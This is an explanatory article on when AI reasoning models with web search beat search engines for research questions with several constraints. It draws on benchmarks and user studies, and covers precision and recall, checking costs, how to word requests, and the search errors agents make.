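# Using AI reasoning models instead of search engines for research questions with several constraints

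## What a multi-constraint query is, and who does the work of answering it

A multi-constraint query is a question whose answer must meet several conditions at once. A public health student may need to find every small country with long life expectancy and good vaccine coverage. A family moving house may want an English city with cheap housing, plenty of green space and no charges for older cars. Often no single web page has the answer, so someone has to collect figures from several places, compare them and rule out the options that don't meet every condition.

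For most of the web's history, the person asking did this work, using a search engine to find the pages. Reasoning models now do much of it. A reasoning model is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Only those that can also search the web and open pages are much use for multi-constraint queries, so from here on "reasoning model" means one that can do both.

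### Constraints, candidates and the order of checking

A *constraint* is a condition that a correct answer must meet, such as a date range, a threshold or a named data source. A *candidate* is an item that the model or the user is considering as a possible answer. Each constraint defines the set of items that satisfy it, and a correct answer lies in the intersection of those sets, so a candidate that fails even one constraint is wrong.

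Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COCOONBENCH*, a test made up of 200 search tasks whose evidence is spread over several languages, turned this into a rule for writing questions. They call the set of candidates that satisfy clue *i* *C*ᵢ and require that

*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ = {*x*\*},

where *x*\* is the one intended target. One of their tasks leads to a film through three clues: a family tie of the director, the archive that restored the film, and details of its studio and release. Together the clues leave one film. Without the studio and release details, two films remain. Zeng and colleagues ran this deletion test on every clue and kept a task only if the loss of any one clue made the answer ambiguous.

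Ordinary users' questions have no such guarantee. Some of their constraints may be redundant, or together they may leave forty candidates, or none, and the user seldom knows in advance which. The film task also shows why a skipped constraint is hard to spot afterwards. The second film meets every constraint except the studio, so it looks right until someone checks the studio.

Constraints also differ in whether a searcher can take them in any order. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents (programs in which a model chooses its own next action) search, distinguishes two types. *Parallel constraints* all apply to the same candidate and can be checked independently, such as a country's population and its life expectancy. *Sequential constraints* form a chain, because at least one of them refers to something the question doesn't name, which the searcher must identify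 before looking up the next. In one example from the study, the agent has to use a 2023 article to identify the winner of a Gracie Award, then use the winner's name to find a coauthored study presented at a conference, and then use that study to find the physical therapist whom the question is about.

Some questions fall between the two types. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a set of 900 research questions for testing AI agents, includes one from a house-hunter. This person wants cities with an average house price under £200,000, then the five English ones among them with the most green space, then the three of those with the highest employment, and finally only those without a clean air zone introduced before 2024. The cities are all known from the start, but the order of the steps matters. Thresholds can be applied in any order, but a ranking depends on which cities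 are still on the list, so a searcher who picked the five English cities with the most green space before applying the price filter would finish with a different list.

### Three kinds of result

Some multi-constraint queries have only one answer. One example is in the copy of DeepSearchQA on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The question is which country exceeded certain death rates from pancreatic cancer, breast cancer and other causes in 2014, with Our World in Data as the only permitted source, and the answer is Slovakia. If the user knows that exactly one country qualifies, the search can stop at the first one that meets every constraint.

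Other queries call for a complete list. Another question in the same set is which EU member states have no monarchy, received more than 100,000 immigrants in 2022, set the voting age for European elections at 18 or above, and had over a fifth of their population at risk of poverty or social exclusion. The correct list is France, Italy, Romania and Portugal. The searcher must find all four and also establish that no other country qualifies. Gupta and colleagues stress the difference between not having found an item yet and knowing that it does not exist. About 65 percent of the answers in DeepSearchQA are sets of items, though that figure includes questions with several parts, such as how many research chairs each of five Canadian universities gained or lost.

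A written synthesis, by contrast, is an explanation or comparison in prose, with citations. An example is an answer to why measles immunisation fell in a particular country. There may be several defensible answers and no official list to check them against. Gupta and colleagues point out that grading such text is also expensive, because it tends to require human reviewers or elaborate automated judges. This is one reason tests of AI search have mostly used questions with short answers.

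Each kind of result needs its own measure of quality. A single answer can be marked right or wrong. A list needs two measures. *Precision* is the share of returned items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct items that were returned. Suppose a model answers the EU question with France, Italy, Romania and two countries that fail a constraint. Three of its five items are correct, so precision is 60 percent. It found three of the four correct countries, so recall is 75 percent. Adding more guesses could raise recall but would probably lower precision. For a synthesis, the basic measure is *citation support*, which is whether the cited page contains the claim it is cited for.

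### What the search engine does, and what it leaves over

A search engine takes one query and returns a ranked list of pages. The user then has to open the pages, find the right column in a table, combine figures from different sources, filter the candidates, choose the next query and decide when to stop. This takes hardly any work for a question with one constraint. With four constraints and a dozen candidates, it takes about fifty checks, or fewer if the early ones eliminate many candidates, and a user who keeps no notes will lose track.

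A reasoning model takes over most of these steps. It runs many searches, reads the pages it opens, uses what it finds to form further queries, and writes an answer. The amount of searching varies with the agent and the set of questions. When Sang and colleagues ran five agents on three sets of questions, the median number of search steps per question ranged from about 5 to 103.

The model still uses a search engine. Zeng and colleagues gave all ten models in their study the same access to Google Search and a tool for fetching pages, so Google's ranking still affected which pages the models found. If a table ranks badly for every query a model tries, the model will miss it, as a person would. The user still has to state the constraints and judge whether the answer meets them.

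An *AI summary* is an AI-written answer above the links on a search results page; Google's AI Overviews are the best-known example. It does more of the reading for the user than a search engine does, but less than a reasoning model, and its few sentences leave little room to show which constraints each candidate meets. *Deep research* is a product mode in which a model searches for minutes or longer and returns a long report with citations. The model and the user divide the work as they do with any reasoning model that searches, but on a larger scale, and the user has far more text to check.

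### A worked example: small countries and measles vaccination

One question in DeepSearchQA comes from someone looking for small countries to use in a case study on vaccinations. They want every country that, in World Bank data for 2023, had a population between 1 and 2 million, a life expectancy of 75 years or more and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85 percent. They want to leave out countries without immunisation data for that year.

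| Constraint | What the user looks up | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Population of 1 to 2 million | World Bank population figures | A table published in 2023 may hold figures for 2022 |
| Life expectancy of at least 75 years | World Bank life expectancy series | The "most recent value" may belong to another year |
| Measles immunisation of at least 85 percent | World Bank series for children aged 12 to 23 months | Coverage with a second dose is a different statistic |
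| World Bank data for 2023 | Source and year of every figure above | Other organisations publish similar tables with other values |
| Immunisation figure exists for 2023 | Gaps in the measles series | An older figure can slip in to fill a blank |

The asker also wanted a comma-separated list with no other text, which affects the format of the answer but not which countries belong in it.

A person using a search engine would sensibly start with population, because it cuts some two hundred countries and territories down to about a dozen. They may well find the World Bank's *Population 2022* (2023), which ranks economies by population in thousands, and copy out the names of those between 1,000 and 2,000. Although the document is dated 1 July 2023, its figures are for 2022. One year makes no difference for most countries, but it might for one close to either limit, so the user needs the 2023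 figures.

The user then has to check life expectancy in 2023 for the dozen or so countries that remain. The World Bank's *Life expectancy at birth, total (years)* lists each country's most recent value and its year. One edition of the page stops at 2022, so a user who copied that column would have figures for the wrong year, as would a user who copied from an edition that ran to 2024. The year can matter for a country like Mauritius, which has around 1.3 million people. United Nations estimates put its life expectancy in 2023 at 74.93 years, which rounds to 75 but falls short of it. The World Bank also draws on Eurostat and national statistical offices, so its figure may differ, and the user needs the World Bank's own 2023 value to decide whether Mauritius stays on the list.

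The user then checks measles immunisation. The World Bank's definition, as republished in DataHub's *Immunization, measles (% of children ages 12-23 months)*, counts a child as immunised after a single dose. Cyprus comfortably clears the first two thresholds, but whether it meets this one depends on the year. *Immunization against measles as a share of children ages 12-23 months*, from the data aggregator Knoema, gives the Cypriot rate as 86 percent in 2021, 84 percent in 2022 and 82 percent in 2023. Cyprus therefore qualifies on the 2021 figure but not on the 2023 one. Estonia is a safer case, since its rate never drops below 87 percent in Knoema's *Immunization against measles*, a table that covers several European countries. The user still has to check the aggregator's figures against the World Bank's own, because the question names the World Bank as the source.

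A careful searcher then keeps the countries that passed all three thresholds and removes any without a 2023 immunisation figure. The constraints are parallel, so starting with measles would produce the same list, but it would leave many more countries to check in the second step.

A small slip in wording can still change the result. The question's thresholds are "75 years or more" and "at least 85%", but Gupta and colleagues write them as ">75" and ">85%" in their outline of the solution. Following the outline would wrongly exclude a country at exactly 85%. This could easily happen, since published immunisation rates are typically whole percentages.

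A reasoning model given this question has to do the same lookups, from the same tables or copies of them, and it can make the same mistakes. A person who builds the list by hand sees the year at the top of each column, but the model returns only a line of country names, as requested, so the user sees neither the years nor the sources. If Cyprus is among the names, nothing on the screen suggests that its figure came from 2021.

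### When the steps have to come in order

Gupta and colleagues describe every DeepSearchQA task as a causal chain, in which each step depends on the one before. That description fits the vaccination question only loosely. Sang and colleagues sorted 50 DeepSearchQA questions into 25 with parallel constraints and 25 with sequential ones.

One question in the set has to be answered in order. It starts with Frank Cordie, who founded a brick company in 2010 in the hope of reviving a city's brick industry. The user wants the names of the streets where that city's elementary schools are, counting only schools that teach up to grade 5. Someone using a search engine has to find the company, then the city, the school district, the schools and the grades they teach, and finally the schools' addresses. They cannot start with the schools, because without the city there are tens of thousands to check.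 According to Hugging Face, the answer is West Boulevard Street and West Curtis Street.

In the vaccination question, a wrong figure for Cyprus affects only whether Cyprus is on the list, but a mistake near the start of a chain ruins everything after it, even if the later steps go smoothly. Gupta and colleagues give the example of asking which cities in the state where LaMotte established a fort have Amtrak stations. The natural reading is Vermont, where the French captain Pierre La Motte built Fort Sainte Anne in 1666. But Antoine de la Mothe Cadillac also founded a fort, in 1701, on the site of present-day Detroit. A searcher who picked Cadillac by mistake would list cities that all have Amtrak stations but are in Michigan instead of Vermont.

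## When to use a reasoning model and when to use a search engine

The Frank Cordie question takes at least five lookups in a fixed order, and a reasoning model can do them all from one request. A search engine is quicker for finding the population of Mauritius. Most questions fall between these two. The choice depends on how many sources the answer has to combine, whether an authoritative page or table already contains it, how recent the facts must be, how serious a mistake would be, and how easily the user can check the result.

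### A procedure for choosing

The user should first count the sources the answer requires. If the answer is one figure on one page, a search engine finds it within seconds for free, and the user sees the figure next to its source and date. A model takes longer and reports the answer in its own words instead of showing the page. For each additional source, a person needs to do at least one more search and read one more page, while the request to a model grows by only a few words. The vaccination question needs three data series for about a dozen countries, so it suits a model.

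Before giving a reasoning model a question with several constraints, it is worth checking briefly whether a page or tool already combines the data. *Impact of a mobile reference application on the efficiency and accuracy* compared three ways of looking up technical details of pacemakers and similar implants, tested with 37 clinicians in Italy and France. With conventional methods, the clinicians averaged 264 seconds per question and got 57 percent right. AI-assisted search took 56 seconds, and 80 percent of the answers were right. A specialised reference app took 53 seconds, and 96 percent were right. The AI's mistakes clustered in multi-constraint questions that combined several technical variables, such as whether a particular device and lead are compatible with MRI scanning.

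Filters on a website can do the same job as a reasoning model when they match the user's constraints. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) reports a study in which 362 people picked the event they would most like to attend from about 4,000 in New York. One group had drop-down filters and a search box, another had an AI chat, and a third had both. The chat group spent 3.57 minutes searching, compared with 2.75 for the filter group, and was less satisfied with both the search and the chosen event. People looking for a particular artist, venue or team did as well with chat as with filters, so it was mainly those just browsing who did worse with chat. Allu and Kagan attribute part of this difference to the empty chat box. Without a menu, people asked for kinds of event that the catalogue didn't contain, or searched too narrowly.

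The next consideration is how recent the facts must be. For a price, a timetable or a vote count, the user should read the current value on the page of the organisation that updates it, because a model may answer from its training or from an old copy of the page. A model can still help to find the right page. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* identifies prices and product availability as the main accuracy concerns in AI shopping research. For a question about 2023 data, freshness hardly matters, but the answer must use data from the right year.

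Users should consider both how serious a mistake would be and how long the answer would take to check. If the question is where to have lunch, the user can simply accept the answer. For a drug dose or a visa rule, the model is useful for finding candidates and sources, but the user has to read the decisive passages. How long that takes depends on the kind of result. A single answer is often quick to confirm even when it was slow to find. Given the name of Cordie's city and a link for each step, a user could verify the streets in a few minutes. The items on a complete list are just as easy to check, but the user has to repeat much of the search to be sure that nothing is missing. A long synthesis may contain dozens of claims, each with its own source to check.

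Someone who settles on a model still has to choose between an ordinary chat with web search and the slower deep research mode. FutureSearch's *A Guide For LLM-Assisted Web Research* (2025) compared 11 commercial tools on research tasks with known answers. ChatGPT with the o3 model and web search came first, ahead of OpenAI's Deep Research, which FutureSearch called expensive and slow. Google's Gemini, however, did better in deep research mode than in chat. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date. Starting with the chat still has a practical advantage, because if the model misreads a constraint, the user can correct it after a minute instead of at the end of a long run.

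### Experiments with the same tasks and different tools

Much of this discussion draws on an experiment that Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues ran in spring 2023 and reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant imagined running a delivery service and chose between two SUVs five times. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length, so each choice depended on four measurements and a little arithmetic. Fifty-one participants used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered from its training and did not search the web. The others used a search engine built on Bing.

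People averaged 1.6 minutes and 1.9 queries per choice with the AI tool, compared with 3.4 minutes and 2.5 queries with the search engine. Queries to the AI tool were more complex, often naming both vehicles and both measurements in one query. The search group needed fewer than four queries because many of them found comparison pages that listed everything together. On the first four pairs, 95 percent of choices were right with AI and 92 percent with search, but the difference was not significant.

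Spatharioti and colleagues had picked the fifth pair because it included a Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. For this pair, 93 percent of the search group chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of the AI group. Thirty of the 51 AI users made a single query, and all 30 followed the answer they received, which was wrong for 23 of them. Most of the 23 had pasted in the question as given, while the seven who got a right answer tended to rephrase it. Nobody who saw a wrong answer asked again, even though the tool had reported an oddly small cargo space for a large SUV.

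The 47 percent figure shows how closely the users' accuracy followed the model's. It doesn't estimate how often AI search fails, because the researchers chose the question for its difficulty. Users who saw only one answer had nothing to compare it with, whereas they might have noticed two different figures for the 4Runner in a page of links.

A much larger study found that AI improved accuracy. *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 1,503 people in the United States to ChatGPT or Google and asked them to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks using set criteria. ChatGPT users were faster and more often right, according to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, which ran the study with an Austrian university. The gap was widest for theme parks, where the relevant information was harder to find. Only 59 percent of ChatGPT users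 picked the best park, compared with 39 percent of Google users. The difficulty of the search probably explains why the two experiments disagree. Car measurements are easy to find, so the search group in the SUV study was right over 90 percent of the time, which left AI little room to improve accuracy.

Other comparisons vary widely in how much time AI saved. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched two political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. *Rethinking Search* (2025) covers university students working on academic problems, and *Talk2X* (2025) covers a chatbot that answers questions about a single website. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, two reviewers and ChatGPT's deep research mode each looked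 for every relevant article on a question about dental implants.

| Study | Without AI | With AI | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 19.8 minutes | 17.9 minutes | Equal gains in knowledge |
| *Rethinking Search* | 24 minutes | 19 minutes; 30 with both tools | Most accurate with both tools |
| *Talk2X* | 20.6 minutes | 13.2 minutes | 69% correct without AI, 88% with it |
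| *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research* | 13 and 15 hours | 19 minutes | AI found 11 of the 23 relevant articles |

Using AI saves anywhere from about a tenth of the time to nearly all of it, probably because it shortens the work of finding and sifting pages but not the time a person needs to absorb the material. People who want to understand a political issue have to read about it whichever tool they use. The dental reviewers spent most of their hours searching for and selecting articles, which the model did for them. It did this badly, missing just over half of the relevant articles. Of the 13 it returned, 11 belonged in the review (85 percent precision, 48 percent recall).

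The students in *Rethinking Search* who used both tools took longest and were the most accurate. A study of health questions gives a reason to doubt that using both always helps. Participants in *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) had a search engine and an AI chat side by side, and 61.4 percent of their final answers were correct, compared with 65 percent in an earlier study with the same questions and only a search engine. These were different people at different times, so the small gap means little. But many participants with both tools accepted the chat's answers without looking them up, and having a second tool doesn't help catch errors unless people use it to check.

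### Professional tasks

Legal work is a harder test because it combines research with judgement and writing. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared law students' work on realistic assignments completed with o1-preview (OpenAI's first reasoning model), with Vincent AI (which retrieves legal sources before answering) or without AI. In five of the six assignments, AI raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent. Because the comparison is with using no AI at all, these gains reflect help with drafting as well as research.

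LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives more detail from an earlier version of the paper. The 127 students' work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professional tone, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. There was mixed evidence that either tool made the work more accurate. The assignments written with o1-preview contained 11 fabrications, compared with three in those written with Vincent AI, which suggests that even a model that reasons well needs access to the sources.

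In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026), five hospital physicians rated answers to difficult cases of their own. For each case, they received an answer from GPT-4o, o1, the medical tool OpenEvidence and a researcher who had searched the literature by hand. Without knowing which was which, they rated the researcher's answers somewhat higher for reliability, clarity and new information, but the overall scores did not differ significantly. The physicians' satisfaction is a weak guide here, because their ratings were unrelated to the accuracy or relevance of the literature that the answers cited.

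### How far the results apply to present models

Hardly any of these experiments tested the kind of tool a reader would use today. GPT-3.5 had no web access. Luettgau and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model, none of which is a reasoning model. Kaiser and colleagues' results date from early 2025 at the latest. The closest match is the dental study, in which a model planned and ran its own searches.

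The error rates are therefore the results least likely to apply to current models. A current model asked about the 4Runner can open the manufacturer's specifications and check which figure applies with the seats folded. The times have also changed, because GPT-3.5 replied almost at once, whereas a reasoning model may search for several minutes. But a reasoning model can also take on questions that would have been hopeless in 2023.

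Participants in Allu and Kagan's study performed equally with each of three chat models, from the older gpt-4.1-mini to gpt-5.4. The same retrieval system picked the events in every case, and the model only worded the reply. The result suggests that a company may not fix a poor search page by switching to a more expensive model, but it provides little evidence about models that choose their own searches.

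The findings about how people used the tools probably carry over best. People sent the AI tools fewer, longer requests and tended to act on the first answer. A better model makes this habit less risky because the first answer is more often right, but it doesn't help the user notice the remaining errors.

### How much checking the saved time will pay for

Suppose a question takes *H* minutes to answer by hand. With a model, the user spends *P* minutes writing the request, *W* minutes waiting and *C* minutes checking. The model saves time as long as

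*P* + *W* + *C* < *H*, or *C* < *H* − *P* − *W*.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even point, the amount of checking that uses up the advantage. Waiting counts only if the user can't do anything else in the meantime. The next table gives assumed times, in minutes, for three kinds of question.

| Question | By hand | Request | Wait | Break-even checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
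| One figure on a well-known page | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The vaccination list | 25 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| A report that draws on many articles | 360 | 10 | 20 | 330 |

For the single figure, any checking makes the model slower than a search engine. For the vaccination list, the result depends on what the model returns. Suppose it names four countries and, for each one, gives a figure, a year and a link for each of the three thresholds. The user then has 12 figures to check, and the model is faster if each check takes less than 85 seconds. At one minute each, checking takes 12 minutes and the whole job takes 20, five minutes less than with a search engine.

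If the model returns only the names, as the asker wanted, the user has to find the three series and look everything up. Checking then takes about as long as the original job, and the total comes to 33 minutes instead of 25. The same happens if the user insists on proof that no country is missing, because they have to start again from the full list of countries. A user who needs to be certain that the list is complete might as well build this list by hand.

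Price shifts the break-even point slightly. If a user pays $20 a month for a subscription, asks 40 questions a month, and values an hour at $20, each question costs 50 cents, or a minute and a half of the user's time. The limit for the vaccination list then falls from 17 minutes to 15.5. Someone who asks only two questions a month would pay $10 for each, or half an hour of their time, and would do better with a free service or a search engine.

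The same arithmetic applies to the experiments. The AI users in the SUV study saved 1.8 minutes per choice. Looking up all four measurements would have taken that long if each took 27 seconds, so a full check would probably have eliminated the time saved. In the dental study, the model saved nearly 13 hours compared with the faster reviewer. Someone could have spent almost an hour checking each of its 13 articles and still finished sooner. That would have exposed the two that didn't belong, but not the 12 that the model had missed.

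Many users will skip the check, which saves time but raises the risk of error. If an unchecked answer from the model is wrong more often than one found with a search engine by a margin *d*, and a mistake is as bad as losing *L* minutes, the expected extra loss is *d* × *L* minutes. On the 4Runner question *d* was 46 percentage points, so saving 1.8 minutes was worthwhile only if a wrong choice was less bad than losing about four minutes. If one question in ten were like that, and the tools were equally accurate on the rest, the limit would be 39 minutes. At one in a hundred it would be six and a half hours. Mistakes on most everyday questions are less serious than that, but buying the wrong delivery van would be worse.

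### When the user wants to see the range of sources

Conventional search can be useful when the user wants to survey sources before, or instead of, getting an answer. A journalist may want to know who has written about a dispute, and a student may want to see how far the experts disagree. A search engine lists separate sources and leaves the comparison to the reader. Ortiz (2026) argues in *What Will Change If You Use An AI Chatbot Instead Of Google* that people who let a chatbot condense the results also hand over the work of judging what is credible.

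There is evidence that AI answers give readers a narrower range of information than ordinary search results do. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compares Google's AI summaries with its ordinary results, using the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries. The summaries linked less often to the little-visited sites that make up most of the web, and their content varied less.

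Medical literature searches show a similar difference in breadth. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, two searches of PubMed, the main database of medical papers, produced 134 articles, of which 41 were relevant. The AI search tool Perplexity took 44 prompts to find 42 relevant articles. The PubMed user sees far more of the field at once, but has to sift out 93 irrelevant articles. The AI tools also differed in consistency. On a scale where 100 means that different people all received the same articles, OpenEvidence scored 87 and ChatGPT 21.

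Defenders of AI search can answer that it may select different pages without covering a narrower range. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2026) found that AI search engines often cover as many topics as conventional search does, while drawing on different pages. The evidence from Aral and colleagues also concerns short AI summaries. A reasoning model that runs dozens of searches has room to cover more, and a user can ask it to list the main positions with a source for each. A page of ten links doesn't show the full range either, especially to someone who opens only the first two.

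This reply is convincing for users who explicitly ask for the range, but less so for those who don't know what to ask for, like the people facing Allu and Kagan's empty chat box. AI search results can also change between runs, as *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* found, so a single answer may omit a position that another run would have included. On an unfamiliar or disputed subject, it therefore makes sense for users to look through a page or two of ordinary results first, then ask the model about the positions they find there.

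## Wording the request, and what the model does with it

A vague request does little harm with a search engine, because the user supplies the missing conditions while looking through the results. A reasoning model fills them in itself, often before its first search, and its answer may not show how. It therefore helps to state the conditions at the start, in a form that someone could check.

### Making each constraint testable

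A constraint is testable if two people looking at the same source would agree on whether a candidate meets it. "A short, well-reviewed animated film" fails this test. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gave AI systems 100 research tasks. One was to find films that are animated but not anime, score 95 percent or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and run for 80 to 85 minutes inclusive. The word "inclusive" makes it clear that an 85-minute film counts.

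A constraint based on a figure needs a source, a date, a unit and a definition. In the vaccination question, whether Cyprus qualifies depends on the year, and "immunised against measles" can mean one dose or two. The unit matters when a quantity is commonly reported in several ways, such as total emissions or emissions per person. Rankings also need a rule for ties, because if two cities share fifth place, "the top five" could mean four, five or six cities. The request should also specify what to report if nothing qualifies, or the model may present a near miss as if it met every condition.

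People often leave details out of their first request. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, an open research agent. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the last version added something. Among these, 45 percent of the first versions lacked a limit on scope, such as a period, place or population, 37 percent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The percentages are rough because only three people took part.

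Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from nearly 900 test questions and gave both versions to three agents, one of them GPT-5.4 with search tools. The answers to the vaguer versions met significantly fewer of the original questions' requirements, but their citations were about as good. When all these details were removed, the share of GPT-5.4's cited documents that supported its claims fell by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A user who checks the links in such an answer will therefore find that they support its claims, even though it answers a slightly different question.

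### A vague request rewritten

Suppose the family looking for a new home asks, "Which English cities have cheap houses, lots of green space and no charges for older cars?" The model has to decide how to interpret each phrase.

| Vague wording | What it leaves open | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| English cities | Whether large towns count, and where a city ends | Official city status; figures for the local authority that contains the city |
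| Cheap houses | The limit, the date and the type of property | Average price of all property types below £200,000 in the UK House Price Index for September 2026 |
| Lots of green space | Parks or all greenery; total area or share | Public green space as a share of the authority's area, from one dataset for all cities |
| No charges for older cars | Which vehicles, and on what date | No zone now in force that charges private petrol or diesel cars |

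The last row shows how a definition can change the answer. Bradford and Sheffield have clean air zones that charge some vans, taxis and lorries but not private cars, whereas Birmingham's zone also charges older private cars. A request for cities "without a clean air zone" would exclude places that suit this family.

The full request could read:

> Consider places in England with official city status. Keep those where the average price of all property types was below £200,000 in the UK House Price Index for September 2026, using the local authority that contains the city. Remove any with a zone now in force that charges private petrol or diesel cars. Rank the rest by public green space as a share of the authority's area. Use one national dataset for all of them and tell me which. Give the top five, including any tied for fifth. For each city, show every figure with its date and a link. List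 separately any city you could not check. If none qualifies, say so, and name the closest one and the condition it fails.

The family doesn't know which green space dataset to use, so the request leaves that choice to the model but requires it to name the dataset and use it throughout. Asking for figures, dates and links makes the answer longer, but it saves the user from looking everything up again.

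Precise wording can be harmful when the user is unsure of a detail. If someone misremembers a founding date and states it as a fact, the model may reject the right company. Writing "around 2010, but I'm not certain" lets the model use the date as a clue without treating it as a requirement.

### When the model asks and when it guesses

Some products open with clarifying questions about gaps in the request. The deep research modes of OpenAI, Perplexity and Google typically did this when Java and colleagues tested them in 2025, and the team told them to proceed using their best judgement. But a gap may only become visible halfway through a search, when two companies turn out to fit the same description.

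In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 463 such problems in 211 questions, most of them in Chinese. In 38 percent of these problems, the description fitted several people, works or organisations. In 27 percent, the question contained a false detail. The rest involved different versions or dates, or an unstated standard for judging or ranking. At each point, the agent could search, answer, or question another model that played the user.

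The best of 11 models got 43.1 percent of the answers right when given no hint that the question might be ambiguous. A prompt telling the models to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary raised average accuracy from 28.6 to 33.7 percent across the ten models with complete results. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 40.8 to 53.1 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 39.8 to 38.9. When models did ask, their questions were usually relevant, so much of the difficulty was in noticing that they needed to ask. A model can't learn from a web page which of two films the user had in mind, and Tao and colleagues also found that models that kept searching when they should have asked often did worse than those that guessed.

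The agents that Wen and colleagues tested seldom detected that a request lacked something important, and when they did, they often went ahead anyway. They filled the gap with assumptions from their training. Their searches were broader and found more new documents, but the agents made no greater use of those documents in later queries.

Not every clarifying question helps, either. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a test built from 518 underspecified queries to the Chinese search engine Baidu, models tended to ask about the user's region, and the automated reply was often "unknown".

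According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, the model handles incomplete requests better than earlier ones, filling routine gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. The announcement gives examples but no measurements for web research. A user of any model can add a sentence such as "Before searching, list my conditions as you understand them, and ask about any that could change the answer." Even if the model asks nothing, the list will show a misreading before the search begins.

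Models have less trouble understanding a complete request than researching the answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, sorted agents' failures into 14 types and concluded that agents struggled less with understanding instructions than with finding and combining evidence.

### The search loop

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe this work as a loop with three possible actions:

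*A* = {search, fetch, stop}.

A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a few lines of text from the page. A fetch returns the content of one page. At step *t*, the model chooses its next action on the basis of the history

*h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the question, each *o* is something the model has observed, such as a results list or a page, and each *a* is an action it has taken. When it chooses to stop, at step *T*, it writes an answer *ŷ* supported by an evidence set *E*_T, the material it has gathered.

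For the Frank Cordie question, the model might first search for his name and "brick company". The results go into the history, and the model fetches a promising article that names the city. It needs the city's name before it can search for the school district.

### From question to queries

The model begins by splitting the question into smaller ones and deciding where to start. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traced failed runs to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, about 78 percent of failures came from a poor early choice of direction. On GAIA, a more varied set of tasks for AI assistants, about 6 percent did, and failures were more common when the agent put its findings together. A user who knows a good starting point, such as a database or the name of an organisation, should include it in the request.

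A model can also lose a constraint between steps. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find a company's main battery supplier in a database and then check the news for a strike at the supplier's port. The agent finds the right supplier but then searches for battery strikes in general and reports on a different company prominent in the news. Sequential constraints like these proved harder than parallel ones. GLM-5.2, an open model, solved 93 percent of the parallel questions at least once in eight attempts, but only 62 percent of those in which it had to turn a finding from the web into a database query.

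Yu and colleagues call a search query *ineffective* if it is too broad, misses the point or repeats an earlier one that found nothing. In one of their cases, an agent looking for a music video searched for bands with "Saint" in their names, videos about grief and various national tragedies. It gave up without settling on a candidate.

A model may also fail to search for something it needs. In the 2026 version of their study, Java and colleagues defined *necessary queries* as the smallest set required to find and extract the information a task asks for, and measured what share of these each system issued. In the table, a dependent query builds on an earlier result, and an independent query starts a separate line of search.

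| System | Necessary queries issued | Dependent queries | Independent queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.0% | 34 | 64 |
| DeepResearcher (open source) | 53.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 52.0% | 15 | 25 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 46.8% | 39 | 24 |

DeepResearcher covered more of the necessary queries with about ten searches than Gemini did with about sixty, so a high search count is a poor sign of thoroughness. Checking whether the model searched for each constraint is more useful. If it looks up only population and life expectancy for the vaccination question, it has no evidence for the measles constraint. The products in the table date from 2025, and current versions may cover more.

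### From snippets to pages

A snippet may contain the right number without the year or definition that goes with it. Yu and colleagues use the term *surface-level skimming* for an agent that relies on snippets instead of opening the pages. In *observation neglect*, the agent has retrieved the evidence but fails to use it.

Websites sometimes block the agent from opening a page. Yu and colleagues found that this happened in 1,127 of 19,574 steps, or almost 6 percent, by the open model MiroThinker-30B. The model also often used the wrong tool, for instance by typing a web address into the search engine. These errors don't necessarily prevent a correct answer. On GAIA, 72 percent of the model's steps contained a technical error, yet it answered 63 percent of the questions correctly because it could try again. If a blocked page is the source named in the request, however, the user may need to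 open it and paste in the relevant passage.

### Changing course, stopping and composing

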